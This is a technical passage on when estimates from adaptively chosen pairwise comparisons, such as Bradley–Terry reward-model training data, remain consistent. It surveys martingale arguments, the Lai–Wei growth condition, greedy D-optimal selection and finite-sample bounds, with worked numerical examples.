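An adaptive rule can change the distribution of an estimate even when it leaves the likelihood unchanged. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and the rule stops after one answer if A wins but requires a second if A loses. A's share of wins is then 1 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, which averages 0.625. With a fixed number of questions, it would average 0.5. Consistency therefore has to be proved separately for adaptive designs.

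### Errors that still average to zero

The proof starts from the gradient of ℓ at the true parameter, θ*:

S = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ.

Statisticians call this gradient the score function, which has nothing to do with the scores of the options. Once the rule has chosen xᵢ, the only random part of the next term is yᵢ, whose mean is pᵢ. Hence

E[(yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ | Hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ] = 0.

A martingale is a sum whose next term has mean zero, whatever has happened so far. The usual example is a gambler's winnings from fair bets. The gambler can choose each stake after seeing the earlier results, but no way of choosing stakes makes a fair bet favourable. Here the feature difference xᵢ plays the role of the stake.

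The terms of a martingale are also uncorrelated, because the earlier of any two terms is already known when the later one arrives. Their variances therefore add as they would for independent terms, and the covariance of S equals the expected value of Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ. If the feature differences are bounded, S is typically of order √n at most, while the information can grow in proportion to n.

However, the error of the estimate is roughly Λ⁻¹S, and the rule affects both factors. For the evenly matched pair, the errors yᵢ − pᵢ sum to 0.5, 0 or −1, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so their mean is zero. Dividing each sum by its number of answers, which is 1, 2 or 2, gives 0.5, 0 or −0.5. With the same probabilities, the mean is 0.125. It is positive because the rule stops when the first error is positive, so no later answer can bring the average down. For the estimate to converge, the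 information has to grow fast enough to outweigh such effects.

### What the proofs assume

The choice of question may depend only on the recorded past and independent random numbers. This rules out the raters who skip questions when they prefer B.

The next answer must also favour the first option with the probability the preference model assumes, σ(θ*ᵀx), whatever the earlier answers were. A rater who tires, or whose taste changes during the session, violates this condition. So does a rater who remembers an earlier answer to the same pair and repeats it, and a hundred such repeats add no information to the first answer. The condition also fails if the preference model has the wrong formula.

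The true parameter must lie in the set the analyst allows. If the analyst restricts a weight to between −1 and 1 but its true value is 2, no amount of data can bring the estimate above 1. A rater who would never choose B over A also falls outside the model, because no finite gap in scores makes the probability of choosing A exactly one.

Finally, the information must grow without limit in every direction. This is enough for a fixed design, but in an adaptive design the information must also grow at some minimum rate.

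### How fast the information must grow

Statisticians settled the rate first for least squares, the standard method for a numerical outcome y = θ*ᵀx + ε, where ε is noise. Let V = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, with smallest eigenvalue λmin and largest eigenvalue λmax. Lai, Robbins and Wei showed in 1979 that, for fixed designs, least squares is strongly consistent exactly when λmin tends to infinity. Hu and Ljung recall in *New Convergence Results for the Least Squares Identification Algorithm* (2008) that researchers in the 1970s generally believed the same would hold for adaptive designs, and that several tried to prove it.

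It does not hold. Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, found a counterexample and proved that a stronger condition is sufficient:

λmin → ∞ and (log λmax)/λmin → 0, with probability one.

They also assumed that the noise has a bounded moment of order slightly above two. Yes-or-no answers always satisfy this, because y − p lies between −1 and 1. If the feature differences are bounded, log λmax grows no faster than log n, as *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* (2023) notes. The information in the least explored direction then only has to grow faster than log n. This is a weak requirement, since the natural logarithm of a million is only 13.8.

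The logarithm comes from the quantity Q = SᵀV⁻¹S, which measures the accumulated errors relative to the design. For least squares, S is the sum of εᵢxᵢ, and the squared error of the estimate is at most Q/λmin. In a fixed design with k weights and yes-or-no answers, Q averages at most k/4, however many answers there are. An adaptive rule chooses each x after seeing the earlier answers, so its choices can depend on the errors in those answers in a way that makes Q larger. Lai and Wei's key lemma, restated in *Stochastic Regression Model with Heteroscedastic Disturbance* (Chang and Lin, 1995), shows that even then Q grows no faster than log λmax. Dividing this bound by λmin gives the condition.

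Lai and Wei called their condition "in some sense the weakest possible". Christopeit and Massmann (2013) explain in *A Note on an Estimation Problem in Models with Adaptive Learning* that this was because of an example in which marginally violating the condition makes least squares inconsistent.

A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose an analyst fits a line y = α + βx when the true α and β are both zero, so y is pure noise with variance 1. The rule sets the next x equal to the average of the earlier x values plus the average of the earlier y values. If the earlier y values average above zero, the next x lies to the right of the earlier x average. The next y has mean zero, so it tends to fall below the earlier y average, and the new point suggests a downward slope. If the earlier y values average below zero, the next point lies to the left and tends to be higher, which also suggests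 a downward slope.

The least-squares slope is a ratio of two sums. If ȳ is the average answer so far, each new point adds, on average, about −ȳ² to the numerator and about ȳ² to the denominator. The estimated slope therefore converges to −1, although the true slope is zero. Since ȳ² averages 1/n after n answers, the denominator, which is the information about the slope, grows like log n. That is just too slow for the Lai–Wei condition. After a million answers, the denominator averages about 13.

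A little randomness would fix the design. If the rule had placed x one unit above or below the running average, at random, on 1,000 of those million occasions, the denominator would be above 1,000 and the estimated slope would typically differ from zero by only about 0.03.

The logarithmic condition is not always necessary, although Hu and Ljung describe it that way. Christopeit and Massmann (2019), in *Strong consistency of the least squares estimator in regression models*, study an economic model in which people's forecasts influence the outcome they are forecasting, and people revise those forecasts in smaller and smaller steps. For some parameter values, (log λmax)/λmin tends to a positive constant, as in Lai and Wei's example, yet least squares is strongly consistent. So at the boundary, the eigenvalues alone do not determine whether the estimate converges. Convergence there can also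 be too slow to be useful. In this model the error shrinks roughly like 1/√(ln n), so halving the error reached with 1,000 observations takes about a trillion.

### From least squares to yes-or-no answers

*Strong consistency of maximum quasi-likelihood estimators in generalized linear models* (Chen, Hu and Ying, 1999) extended both results to a family of models that includes logistic regression, and therefore the Bradley–Terry model.

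| | Fixed design | Adaptive design |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of information | λmin → ∞ | λmin / log λmax → ∞ |
| Feature differences | Bounded | Bounded |
| Errors y − p | For example, independent with bounded variance | Mean zero given the past, with a bounded moment above the second |
| Squared error of the estimate | Smaller order than (log λmin)^(1+δ)/λmin, for any δ > 0 | At most of order (log λmax)/λmin |

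Suppose a designer asks about some rarely tested feature only in comparisons 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that the information about it grows like log n. The estimate still converges if the designer fixed the whole list of comparisons in advance, but the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence if earlier answers influenced the list.

Both results require bounded feature differences because lopsided comparisons can make V grow while the Fisher information does not. Chen and colleagues take a single weight with true value 1 and ask comparisons with feature differences x = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sum of x² tends to infinity, but the predicted answers become near-certain so quickly that the total Fisher information is only about 1.6. With a probability of about 1 in 700, the rater gives the less likely answer to the first three questions and the more likely answer to all the others. The estimate then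 stays below 1/2 forever. With bounded feature differences, p(1 − p) cannot fall below some positive number, so V and the Fisher information grow at the same rate.

According to den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Mean Square Convergence Rates for Maximum Quasi-Likelihood Estimators*, the proof of the adaptive theorem contains a mistake, which Zhang and Liao (2008) reported in *On some problems of weak consistency of quasi-maximum likelihood estimates*. One step does fail when there are several weights, because it squares both sides of an inequality between two matrices. Squaring preserves inequalities between positive numbers but not between matrices in general.

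For the logistic model, the conclusion still follows from Lai and Wei's bound on Q. Consider a point θ* + u at a distance r from the truth. Since the feature differences are bounded, the slope of the logistic curve stays above some m > 0 for every parameter value within that distance. The rate at which ℓ changes as one moves outwards through the point, multiplied by r, is uᵀ∇ℓ(θ* + u), and this satisfies

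uᵀ∇ℓ(θ* + u) ≤ √(Q · uᵀVu) − m uᵀVu.

The first term bounds the outward push on the estimate from the accumulated errors, and the second is the pull of the data back towards the truth. The right-hand side is negative whenever uᵀVu exceeds Q/m². At distance r from the truth, uᵀVu is at least r²λmin, while Q is at most of order log λmax. Under the growth condition, ℓ therefore eventually falls in every outward direction at that distance. Because ℓ is concave, it keeps falling farther out, so the maximum lies within r of the truth. The argument works for every r > 0, which proves strong consistency.

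Den Boer and Zwart prove consistency for a wider class of models, but they require λmin to grow at least as fast as n^α for some α above 1/2. For logistic regression, their bound on the mean squared error is of order log n divided by a guaranteed lower limit on λmin. The bound applies once the number of answers exceeds a random but finite threshold, after which a solution near the truth always exists.

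The growth condition allows very uneven designs. Chen and colleagues apply it to experiments that search for the dose that kills half the animals. The doses converge on that value, so nearly all are almost the same. With suitable step sizes, λmin still grows like a power of n, which is enough for consistency.

Confidence intervals require stronger conditions than consistency does. Christensen and colleagues show that the usual normal approximation holds if the average information per comparison converges to a fixed invertible matrix and some technical conditions are met. Information in every direction then grows in proportion to n. A design whose λmin grows like √n can give a consistent estimate without meeting this condition.

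All these results for yes-or-no answers assume that an option's score is linear in the unknown weights, as it is when developers train only the last layer of a reward model. Skouras (2000), in *Strong consistency in nonlinear stochastic regression models*, gives separate conditions for least squares in nonlinear models.

### An option dropped for good

Some natural rules fail the growth condition. Suppose a new option beats a reference option 60% of the time, and a rule permanently drops any option that loses three comparisons in a row. The new option loses its first three with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. If that happens, the rule never selects it again, so its estimate stays too low however many comparisons of other options follow.

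The rule is worse in the long run than this figure suggests, because a run of three losses is certain to occur eventually if the comparisons continue. The rule drops the option within 10 comparisons with probability 31%, within 50 with probability 89%, and within 100 with probability 99%. It takes about 24 comparisons on average.

This rule satisfies every other assumption. It uses only recorded answers, the preference model is right, the true gap of ln 1.5 is a permitted value, and the likelihood has its usual form. But if the rule drops the option after three answers, the information about its score stays at 3 × 0.24 = 0.72. Comparisons of other options can make up for this in the linear model if they vary the same features, but not in a model where each option has its own score.

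The designer can avoid the problem by occasionally asking about dropped options again. Reserving comparisons 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for dropped options uses only 100 of the first 10,000 questions. If the number of options is fixed, the information about each then grows like √n, far faster than log n.

### Incomplete learning

Researchers in sequential control, where a decision-maker has to act well while still learning, call this kind of failure incomplete learning. It can happen without any explicit rule for dropping options, because the decision that looks best may produce no evidence against the belief that led to it.

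A shop sells 10 − z units a day, on average, at price z. The best price is 5, which brings in 25 a day. The owner believes demand is 12 − 1.5z. Under that belief the best price is 4, and the owner expects to sell six units a day, which is also the true demand at that price. The owner can charge 4 for years, see sales match the forecast, and never learn that a higher price would earn more. Since every observation has the same price, V has an eigenvalue of zero.

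Varying the price would expose the error, but den Boer and Zwart note that it usually reduces short-term revenue. They report that in certain pricing problems, λmin grows like √n under the best balance between learning and earning. Chen and colleagues note that in linear systems under feedback control, most optimal control rules make λmin vanishingly small relative to λmax.

A system that mainly shows users the responses it already rates highly is in the shop owner's position. A designer who only wants to estimate preferences has no revenue to protect, but can make the same mistake by discarding options early to save money.

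### When one group always wins

Consistency also requires that a finite estimate exists. Ford's condition for this is that no group of options won every comparison with the rest. One can check this by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The estimates are finite if the arrows lead, directly or through other options, from every option to every other. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the arrows form a loop, so the estimates are finite, and the three scores are equal. Without C's win over A, no arrow leads back to A, and the estimated gaps are infinite.

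Statisticians call this problem separation. In a model with features, it occurs when some change to the weights would make at least one recorded answer more probable and none less probable. The likelihood then keeps increasing as the weights move further in that direction. For example, if a rater chose the longer summary every time, a larger weight on length always gives a higher likelihood.

Separation is normal early on and usually temporary. If A beats B 95% of the time, A wins all of the first 20 comparisons with probability 36%, but all of the first 100 with probability only 0.6%. A single win for B makes the estimate finite, but an adaptive rule can prevent that win by no longer asking for the comparison. If a rule drops an option after three straight losses, the option's estimated score stays at minus infinity.

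Regularisation, which means adding a penalty on large weights, makes the estimate finite. With the penalty ½θ² on a single gap, the estimate solves

Σᵢ (yᵢ − σ(θ)) = θ.

One win in one comparison gives an estimate of 0.40, or a predicted win rate of 60%. Ten wins in ten give an estimate of 1.63, or 84%. The penalty has little effect when there is plenty of data. It lowers the estimate from 0.99 to 0.95 if A wins 73 of 100 comparisons, and by only about 0.0005 if A wins 7,300 of 10,000. A fixed penalty does not affect consistency as long as the information keeps growing.

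The result changes if the penalty grows with the data. Software often minimises the average loss per answer plus a fixed penalty, which is equivalent to minimising the total loss plus a penalty proportional to the number of answers. If the fixed penalty is 0.005θ², the estimate for the 73% pair is 0.95 at both 100 and 10 million answers. To keep the estimate consistent, the analyst has to reduce the penalty on the average loss as answers accumulate.

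Regularisation does not fix the estimate for a dropped option either. After three losses, the penalty ½θ² gives an estimated gap of −0.88 and a predicted win rate of 29%, whereas the gap without the penalty would be minus infinity. The true win rate is 60%, and no further answers will arrive to correct the estimate. The finite estimate is also harder to recognise as wrong than the infinite one.

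## Whether maximising information meets the conditions

A rule that drops an option after three straight losses fails because it stops collecting information about that option. The D-optimal rule has no instruction to keep exploring either. It selects the comparison with the largest w xᵀΛ⁻¹x, which accounts for only the next answer, and it computes w and Λ at an estimate that may be wrong. In the Bradley–Terry model, it still does not settle on a few comparisons and neglect the rest. A neglected direction keeps a large variance xᵀΛ⁻¹x while the variance elsewhere falls, until a comparison in that direction has the highest score.

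### Why the rule returns to a neglected direction

Suppose several new options each have their own score, and the pool contains only comparisons between a new option and a fixed reference option. Without a prior, Λ is then diagonal. If option i has nᵢ answers, its entry is nᵢwᵢ, so

wᵢ xᵀΛ⁻¹x = wᵢ / (nᵢwᵢ) = 1/nᵢ.

The weight wᵢ cancels, so the rule selects the option with the fewest answers, however wrong the current estimates are. An option that lost its first three comparisons gets another question once every other option has four answers. The analyst only has to keep that option's estimate finite, for example by setting limits on the scores.

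Uncertainty sampling lacks this protection, because it selects the pair whose estimated gap is nearest to zero. With the penalty ½θ², an option that has lost all three of its comparisons with the reference has an estimated gap of −0.88. If another option is evenly matched with the reference, its estimated gap may stay closer to zero forever, and uncertainty sampling then never compares the first option again.

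Larger pools need a more general argument. Let M be the average information per answer at the current estimate, and let d(x) = w xᵀM⁻¹x. This is n times the earlier score, so the rule selects the comparison with the largest d(x). If a comparison has received a share s of the answers, those answers contribute s w xxᵀ to M, so the comparison's d(x) is at most 1/s. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz argument, the largest d(x) in the pool is at least k, the number of weights. The rule therefore never selects a comparison that already has more than 1/k of the answers, which is a tenth when there are ten weights.

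This cap does not by itself make the questions cover every direction, because many different comparisons could leave the same feature unchanged. Freise, Gaffke and Schwabe (2019), in *The adaptive Wynn-algorithm in generalized linear models with univariate response*, prove a bound for that case. If a share v of the answers comes from comparisons in one lower-dimensional subspace, then some comparison outside the subspace has

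d(x) ≥ 1/(1 − v).

If 99% of the answers so far concern pairs of summaries of equal length, some pair of unequal length has a d(x) of at least 100, while the average d(x) over all the answers so far is k. If the share is 99.9%, that minimum rises to 1,000.

### From Wynn's algorithm to its adaptive form

Henry Wynn studied this rule in 1970 for linear regression, where every answer is equally noisy and the design does not depend on θ. He proved that the average information converges to that of a D-optimal design, even though the rule involves no planning ahead.

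This holds because log det M is concave. One more question at x changes log det M by about (d(x) − k)/n. If log det M is g below its maximum, concavity implies that the largest d(x) exceeds k by at least g. Each new question therefore narrows the gap by about g/n or more. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the gap cannot stay above any fixed positive value.

In the Bradley–Terry model w depends on θ, which makes the argument circular. The design approaches the D-optimal one if the estimates converge, and the estimates converge if the design collects enough information in every direction. In 1993 Chaudhuri and Mykland avoided this circularity by using a fixed design for the first observations and the current estimate to choose each later one. *Optimal Relevant Subset Designs in Nonlinear Models* (2021) describes the same arrangement. A fixed initial design that covers every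 direction can provide enough information on its own, even if it uses only √n of the n questions.

When only one parameter is unknown, a design cannot neglect one direction in favour of another. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) studies computerised tests that estimate a pupil's ability by choosing the difficulty of each item. The same mathematics applies to a new chess player who meets opponents of known strength. A player who wins the first game faces stronger opponents until the first loss, and a player who loses it faces weaker opponents until the first win, so that a finite estimate exists. After that, each opponent's strength equals the player's current estimated strength. Chang and Ying prove that the estimate is strongly consistent and that its variance after n games approaches 4/n, the lowest value that a designer who knew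 the player's strength could achieve. After 100 games the standard error would be about 0.2.

Their result changes when items also differ in discrimination, a factor a that multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty and plays the same role as the size of the feature difference. Maximising information then means making a infinite, but such an item gives no information unless its difficulty exactly equals the ability. Chang and Ying show that the estimate can fail to converge if the kth item has a = k³, because each answer moves the estimate too little to correct an early error. If a = 1/k, the total information never exceeds 0.41, however long the test. Their theorem therefore requires a to stay between two fixed positive limits. They also recommend saving the more discriminating items until the ability estimate has improved.

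According to *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design* (Freise, Gaffke and Schwabe, 2023), Luc Pronzato was the first to analyse the adaptive form of Wynn's algorithm, in 2010. Pronzato assumed a finite candidate set and saturated identifiability, the condition that any k different questions determine all k parameters. Comparisons often violate this condition. With four options, A, B, C and D, and one score fixed at zero, three scores are unknown, but the three comparisons among A, B and C give no information about D.

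### Consistency whatever estimate guides the choices

Freise, Gaffke and Schwabe's 2019 theorems do not require saturated identifiability. They cover generalised linear models, including the logistic model, and allow an infinite candidate set. Their assumptions translate as follows.

| Assumption | Meaning for comparisons |
|---|---|
| The candidate set is compact | The set of feature differences is closed and bounded, as in any finite pool |
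| The parameter set is compact | The analyst searches for the weights within fixed limits, and the true weights lie within them |
| The features span the space | No feature or combination of features cancels in every comparison; with separate scores, the comparisons link all the options |
| θ changes only the size of each information term | This holds in the Bradley–Terry model, where the size factor p(1 − p) is always positive |
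| The starting design has invertible information | The first feature differences span every direction |
| Each answer follows the model, given the past | The rater picks the first option with probability σ(θ*ᵀx), whatever the earlier answers were |

Freise and colleagues call the limits on the parameters "somewhat disturbing" but could not do without them. In practice, the limits also prevent infinite estimates, because the likelihood always has a maximum on a closed and bounded set.

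The bound 1/(1 − v) does not complete the proof, because a comparison inside an overused subspace may also be rare and may therefore have a large d(x). The proof therefore proceeds one dimension at a time. It first shows that the questions cannot concentrate on feature differences near zero, then that they cannot concentrate near a line, a plane, and so on up to subspaces of k − 1 dimensions. At each stage, once the share of questions near a subspace passes some threshold, the next question must lie elsewhere, so the share falls.

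There are constants ε > 0 and α < 1 such that, once enough questions have been asked, at most a share α of them have √w x within a distance ε of any given subspace of dimension k − 1. Each remaining question contributes at least ε² to the information in the direction perpendicular to that subspace, so the smallest eigenvalue of M is at least ε²(1 − α). With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9, for example, this bound would be 0.001, and the total information in the least known direction would be at least 10 after 10,000 answers. The proof does not supply useful values of ε and α for a particular pool, but it shows that the information in every direction grows in proportion to n, and consistency requires only slightly more than log n.

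This holds for any sequence of parameter values the designer puts into the selection formula. The proof of Theorem 3.3 uses this to show that the maximum likelihood estimate is strongly consistent whichever estimator the designer uses to choose comparisons. The designer could use a penalised estimate, an estimate from half the data, or the same wrong guess throughout, as long as the analyst fits all the answers by maximum likelihood at the end.

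Choosing comparisons using a poor guess at θ still makes the estimate less precise. In the earlier example with one weight, a designer who always chose x as if θ were 1, when it was really 3, would need about eleven times as many answers for the same precision as one who knew the true value.

If the guiding estimates do converge to the truth, M converges to M*, the information matrix of the design that would be D-optimal for the true weights. Theorem 3.4 then gives

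√n (θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, M*⁻¹),

provided that θ* lies strictly inside the limits. The maximum likelihood estimate can itself serve as the guide, since Theorem 3.3 has already shown that it converges. This resolves the circularity. In the limit, an adaptive designer who starts out ignorant of θ gets the same confidence region as one who knew θ and planned the D-optimal experiment in advance. The usual intervals, computed from the estimated information, are also valid for large n.

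Freise and colleagues (2023) extend the theory to batches of k comparisons, with each batch chosen to maximise the determinant of that batch alone. The estimates are still consistent and asymptotically normal under suitable assumptions, but the design is guaranteed to be D-optimal only if some D-optimal design uses only k different comparisons. This condition fails for three options that are nearly but not exactly evenly matched. There are two unknown scores, so each batch contains two comparisons, and eventually every batch omits the most lopsided of the three pairs. The D-optimal design would give that pair almost a third of the questions. Omitting it lowers the determinant by about a quarter, and making up for this takes about 15% more answers.

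### Models in which the rule stops exploring

Maximising information leads back to neglected directions only if repeated questions become less informative. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information gained from repeating a question falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of times it has been asked. Paninski proved the corresponding theorem for the Bayesian rule that maximises expected information gain. He describes consistency as the hard part of the proof and gives examples in which consistency fails.

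In one of them, each question is a number x between −1 and 1, and the answer is yes or no. The probability of a yes is, say, 90% between an unknown negative threshold and zero, 70% between an unknown positive threshold and 1, and 50% everywhere else. The experimenter wants to find both thresholds. Because the probability jumps at each threshold, a well-placed question about the negative one always has the same expected information gain, however precisely the experimenter already knows it. That gain is larger than the gain from any question about the positive threshold, where the jump is smaller. An experimenter who follows the rule therefore asks about the negative threshold forever and never learns the positive one, although questions chosen at random would reveal both. Paninski's theorem excludes this case by requiring probabilities that vary smoothly with the parameters, as they do with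 the logistic curve.

The other examples have infinitely many parameters, each with its own question. After one or a few answers about a parameter, a question about an untouched one offers more information, so the rule selects that instead and no parameter is ever estimated accurately. A Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each option would have the same problem if new options kept arriving. Describing the options by a fixed list of features avoids it, because a new option adds no new weights. Paninski suggests asking occasional random questions, at a decreasing rate, which should restore consistency in many cases without slowing the growth of information.

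An experiment can therefore gain a lot of information in total and still leave one parameter completely unknown. This matters for results such as those in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic strategies* (2015), which considers questions of unequal cost. Its rule selects the question with the highest expected information gain per unit of expected cost. A theorem due to Kujala shows that the total gain divided by the total cost approaches the best available ratio, if that ratio stays constant whatever the earlier answers were. Such a rule would be useful for comparisons, because reading two long essays takes a rater longer than reading two sentences. But the theorem does not cover the Bradley–Terry model, where the best available gain shrinks as answers accumulate.

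### Other criteria and the limiting shares

Li and Zhao (2024), in *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation*, prove similar results for a family of criteria that includes D and A. They describe the case of several parameters as open, although Freise and colleagues had already solved it for the D-criterion in generalised linear models. Li and Zhao add results for other criteria and models, and show what share of the questions each comparison receives.

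They illustrate the difficulty with a test of two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂. Three questions are available, with probabilities of a correct answer of

σ(θ₁ − 0.1), σ(θ₂) and σ(θ₁/2 + θ₂).

No single question identifies both abilities, so the estimate can be consistent only if at least two of the three questions are asked infinitely often. The best mixture of questions depends on the unknown abilities. For θ = (1, 0), total variance is smallest when the three questions make up about 51%, 38% and 11% of those asked. If θ₁ stays at 1 but θ₂ is large, the third question becomes unnecessary. A one-step-ahead rule does not explicitly calculate this mixture.

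Li and Zhao analyse two versions of the greedy rule. GI0 calculates the criterion after adding each candidate and selects the candidate with the best value. GI1 replaces this calculation with a linear approximation. For the D-criterion, both select the candidate with the largest w xᵀΛ⁻¹x. For the A-criterion, GI1 keeps only the numerator, w xᵀΛ⁻²x, of the closed formula. The denominator approaches one as information accumulates, so the two versions eventually agree. The theorems do not cover the E-criterion, which depends only on the smallest eigenvalue.

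The general theorems require many conditions, but Corollary 5.1 shortens the list for generalised linear models. The candidate set must be finite and span every direction, and the true parameter must lie inside a compact, convex set. For a Bradley–Terry model with separate scores, Corollary 5.3 replaces the spanning condition with the requirement that the available comparisons link all the options. The maximum likelihood estimate is then strongly consistent under either version of the rule. Li and Zhao also prove that the rule keeps giving a positive share of the questions to some set of comparisons sufficient to identify all the parameters. Many other sequential methods ensure this by reserving a first stage for exploration, or by asking random questions with a fixed probability.

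If the criterion has a single best mixture, the actual shares converge to it, and the estimate is asymptotically normal with the covariance for that mixture. There may be several best mixtures, for example when two pairs of summaries have the same feature difference and can exchange shares without changing the information. The value of the criterion still converges to its optimum then, and the shortfall shrinks faster than n^(−β) for every β below 1/2.

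The rule is also asymptotically optimal for estimation when the criterion matches the measure of error. For mean squared error, the matching criterion is the A-criterion. Under some further conditions, n times the mean squared error then converges to the lowest value any unbiased estimator could reach with any adaptive design. The maximum likelihood estimate is itself biased in finite samples, so this bound alone does not rule out a biased estimator with lower error. Li and Zhao therefore add a second bound, on the worst-case error over parameter values close to the truth, which also applies to biased estimators that behave regularly there.

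The results also hold for experiments without a fixed length. The designer may stop when the estimated standard error of some quantity, or the estimated total squared error, falls below a limit c. As c approaches zero, the estimates at the stopping time are still consistent and asymptotically normal. Stopping after a single favourable answer can bias an average considerably, but with a small c the experiment continues until one more answer hardly changes the estimates.

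### Simulations and the sushi data

In the test of two abilities with θ = (1, 0), Li and Zhao compared the greedy rules with random selection and with two benchmarks that used the true abilities to calculate the best shares. Over 20,000 simulated runs, GI0 and GI1 had about the same mean squared error as the better benchmark and a lower error than uniform random selection. By the asymptotic formula, uniform selection needs only about 12% more answers in this case to reach the same error.

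After 50 answers, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95.4% of 1,000 runs for GI0 and 95.8% for GI1. When the designer stopped at a standard error of 0.1, the figures were 95.5% and 93.8%. So the asymptotic intervals can work well with few answers, at least in a model with two parameters and three questions.

Li and Zhao also tested how the limits on the parameters affect the ranking, by simulating comparisons among 51 options with 102 available pairs and true scores between −2 and 2. Limits of ±2, which matched the true range, gave the best ranking. Limits of ±1 excluded some of the true scores but did about as well with fewer than 500 answers, and worse after that. Limits of ±3 and ±5 did worse at first but later overtook ±1. Wide limits are therefore better when the analyst is unsure of the range and can collect many answers.

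Computing time can matter as much as the number of questions. In a timing test with 501 options and all 125,250 pairs, GI1 took about two hours, and GI0 took six days even with parallel computing. GI0 was slow because it inverted a new matrix for every candidate. The closed formula for the A-criterion avoids these inversions, so it would remove most of the difference.

Li and Zhao tested the selection rules on real answers from a survey in which 5,000 people each ranked 10 of 100 kinds of sushi. Each ranking gives 45 pairwise results, for a total of 225,000, covering 4,809 of the 4,950 possible pairs. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the results and treated its scores as the truth. Each rule started from 99 comparisons that linked all the kinds of sushi, then drew further results from the data. Li and Zhao measured accuracy by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus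 the share in the wrong order. Across 100 repetitions with up to about 4,000 comparisons, GI0 and GI1 ranked the sushi more accurately than uniform selection or uncertainty sampling.

Uncertainty sampling performed poorly, which fits the theory, since that rule doesn't account for how much the designer already knows about a pair. But the test is easier than a live survey in one respect, because the true ranking comes from the same model and data that the rules use. The answers are also more consistent than separate comparisons would be, because one person's ranking of ten kinds of sushi cannot place A above B, B above C and C above A.

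### Asking the same question again

All these theorems assume that the designer can repeat a comparison without limit and receive a new, independent answer each time. The rule relies heavily on this assumption. For ten weights, some D-optimal design uses at most 56 different comparisons, so following it for 10,000 questions means asking each one about 180 times.

If raters remember their first answers, most of those repeats add no information. Suppose 20 raters each answer the same question five times and give the same answer every time. If about 73% of the answers favour A, the formula for 100 independent answers gives a standard error of 0.23 for the gap. Only 20 of the answers are independent, so the correct figure is about 0.50. The selection rule also counts five times the information that the answers contain, so it moves on to other directions too early.

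Giving each repeat to a new rater avoids this, as in the sushi data, where no participant contributed more than one result for the same pair. The weights then have to describe a population of raters instead of one person.

The designer can also use a new pair with the same feature difference, x. In the linear model the probability of an answer depends only on x, so a new pair of summaries that differ by two facts and two sentences is equivalent to an old pair that differed in the same way. Computerised tests do this when they give a pupil a new item of similar difficulty. Chang and Ying note that their theory assumes an infinite pool of items, while real pools are finite, and they recommend checking each design by simulation. If every option has its own separate score, no other pair has the same x, so the designer has to repeat the comparison itself or estimate the difference between the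 two scores indirectly, through comparisons with other options.

Many candidate pools offer each comparison only once, which affects the proof. The largest d(x) is at least k because the comparisons already asked have an average d(x) of k. If those comparisons leave the pool, all the remaining ones may have a smaller d(x), and the information in some direction can then level off. Suppose only 20 pairs in a pool of 10,000 differ in some feature, each by one unit. Asking about all 20 gives at most 20 × 0.25 = 5 units of information about that feature's weight, so its standard error stays above about 0.45. No selection rule can improve on that without new pairs. All rules that exhaust the pool also end up asking the same questions, so adaptive selection can only help while some comparisons are still unanswered.

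The theorems also assume that the features and the number of weights stay fixed as answers accumulate. Li and Zhao point out that their consistency results fail when there are at least as many parameters as answers. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 last-layer weights, so the results fail for any experiment on them with 4,096 answers or fewer. If the developers retrain the whole network between batches, φ changes, and the old Λ no longer measures the information about the new weights. The developers can recompute every past feature difference with the new φ before selecting the next batch, but the new φ depends on the earlier answers, and the proofs assume that it does not.

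## What theory says about a limited budget

Consistency does not bound the error after 500 answers. For example, an estimator that returns zero for the first million answers and the maximum likelihood estimate after that is still consistent. The asymptotic normality theorem for the greedy D-optimal rule has the same limitation, because it does not show how many answers are needed for the normal approximation to be accurate. Finite-sample theory is the study of bounds that hold for a stated number of answers.

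### The form of the bounds

Bounds for the logistic model usually measure the error relative to the information collected. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use a bound that Jun, Jain and colleagues proved in 2021. For any comparison x, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|xᵀ(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ 2.4 √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x) · √ln(2(2 + m)/δ),

where m is the number of different comparisons in the design and Λ is the information at the true weights. The first square root, the norm of x in the inverse information matrix, is the approximate standard error of the score gap. The bound therefore has the shape of an ordinary confidence interval with a larger multiplier. For a single pair and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 5.25 instead of 1.96.

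The bound applies only after many answers. Every comparison in the design must have xᵀΛ⁻¹x below 1/γ, where γ = 64(k ln 6 + ln((2 + m)/δ)) and k is the number of weights. A single pair with a 73% favourite meets this condition after about 1,900 answers. With ten weights and 56 different comparisons, γ is about 1,600. The average of w xᵀΛ⁻¹x over n answers is k/n, and w is at most 1/4, so no design can meet the condition with fewer than 4kγ answers, or about 64,000 in this example. The estimate may be accurate much earlier, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

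Jun and colleagues' bound also requires a fixed design. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that allows adaptive questions and holds at every sample size at once. With V = λI + Σ xxᵀ, where λ is a small constant, it states that

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ V (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ β²,

where β² is of order κ[ln(1/δ) + k ln(n/k)] + λ. Because the bound covers every direction simultaneously, β grows roughly like √k. The typical standard error of a score gap also grows like √k for a given n, so the guaranteed error for such a gap grows roughly in proportion to k.

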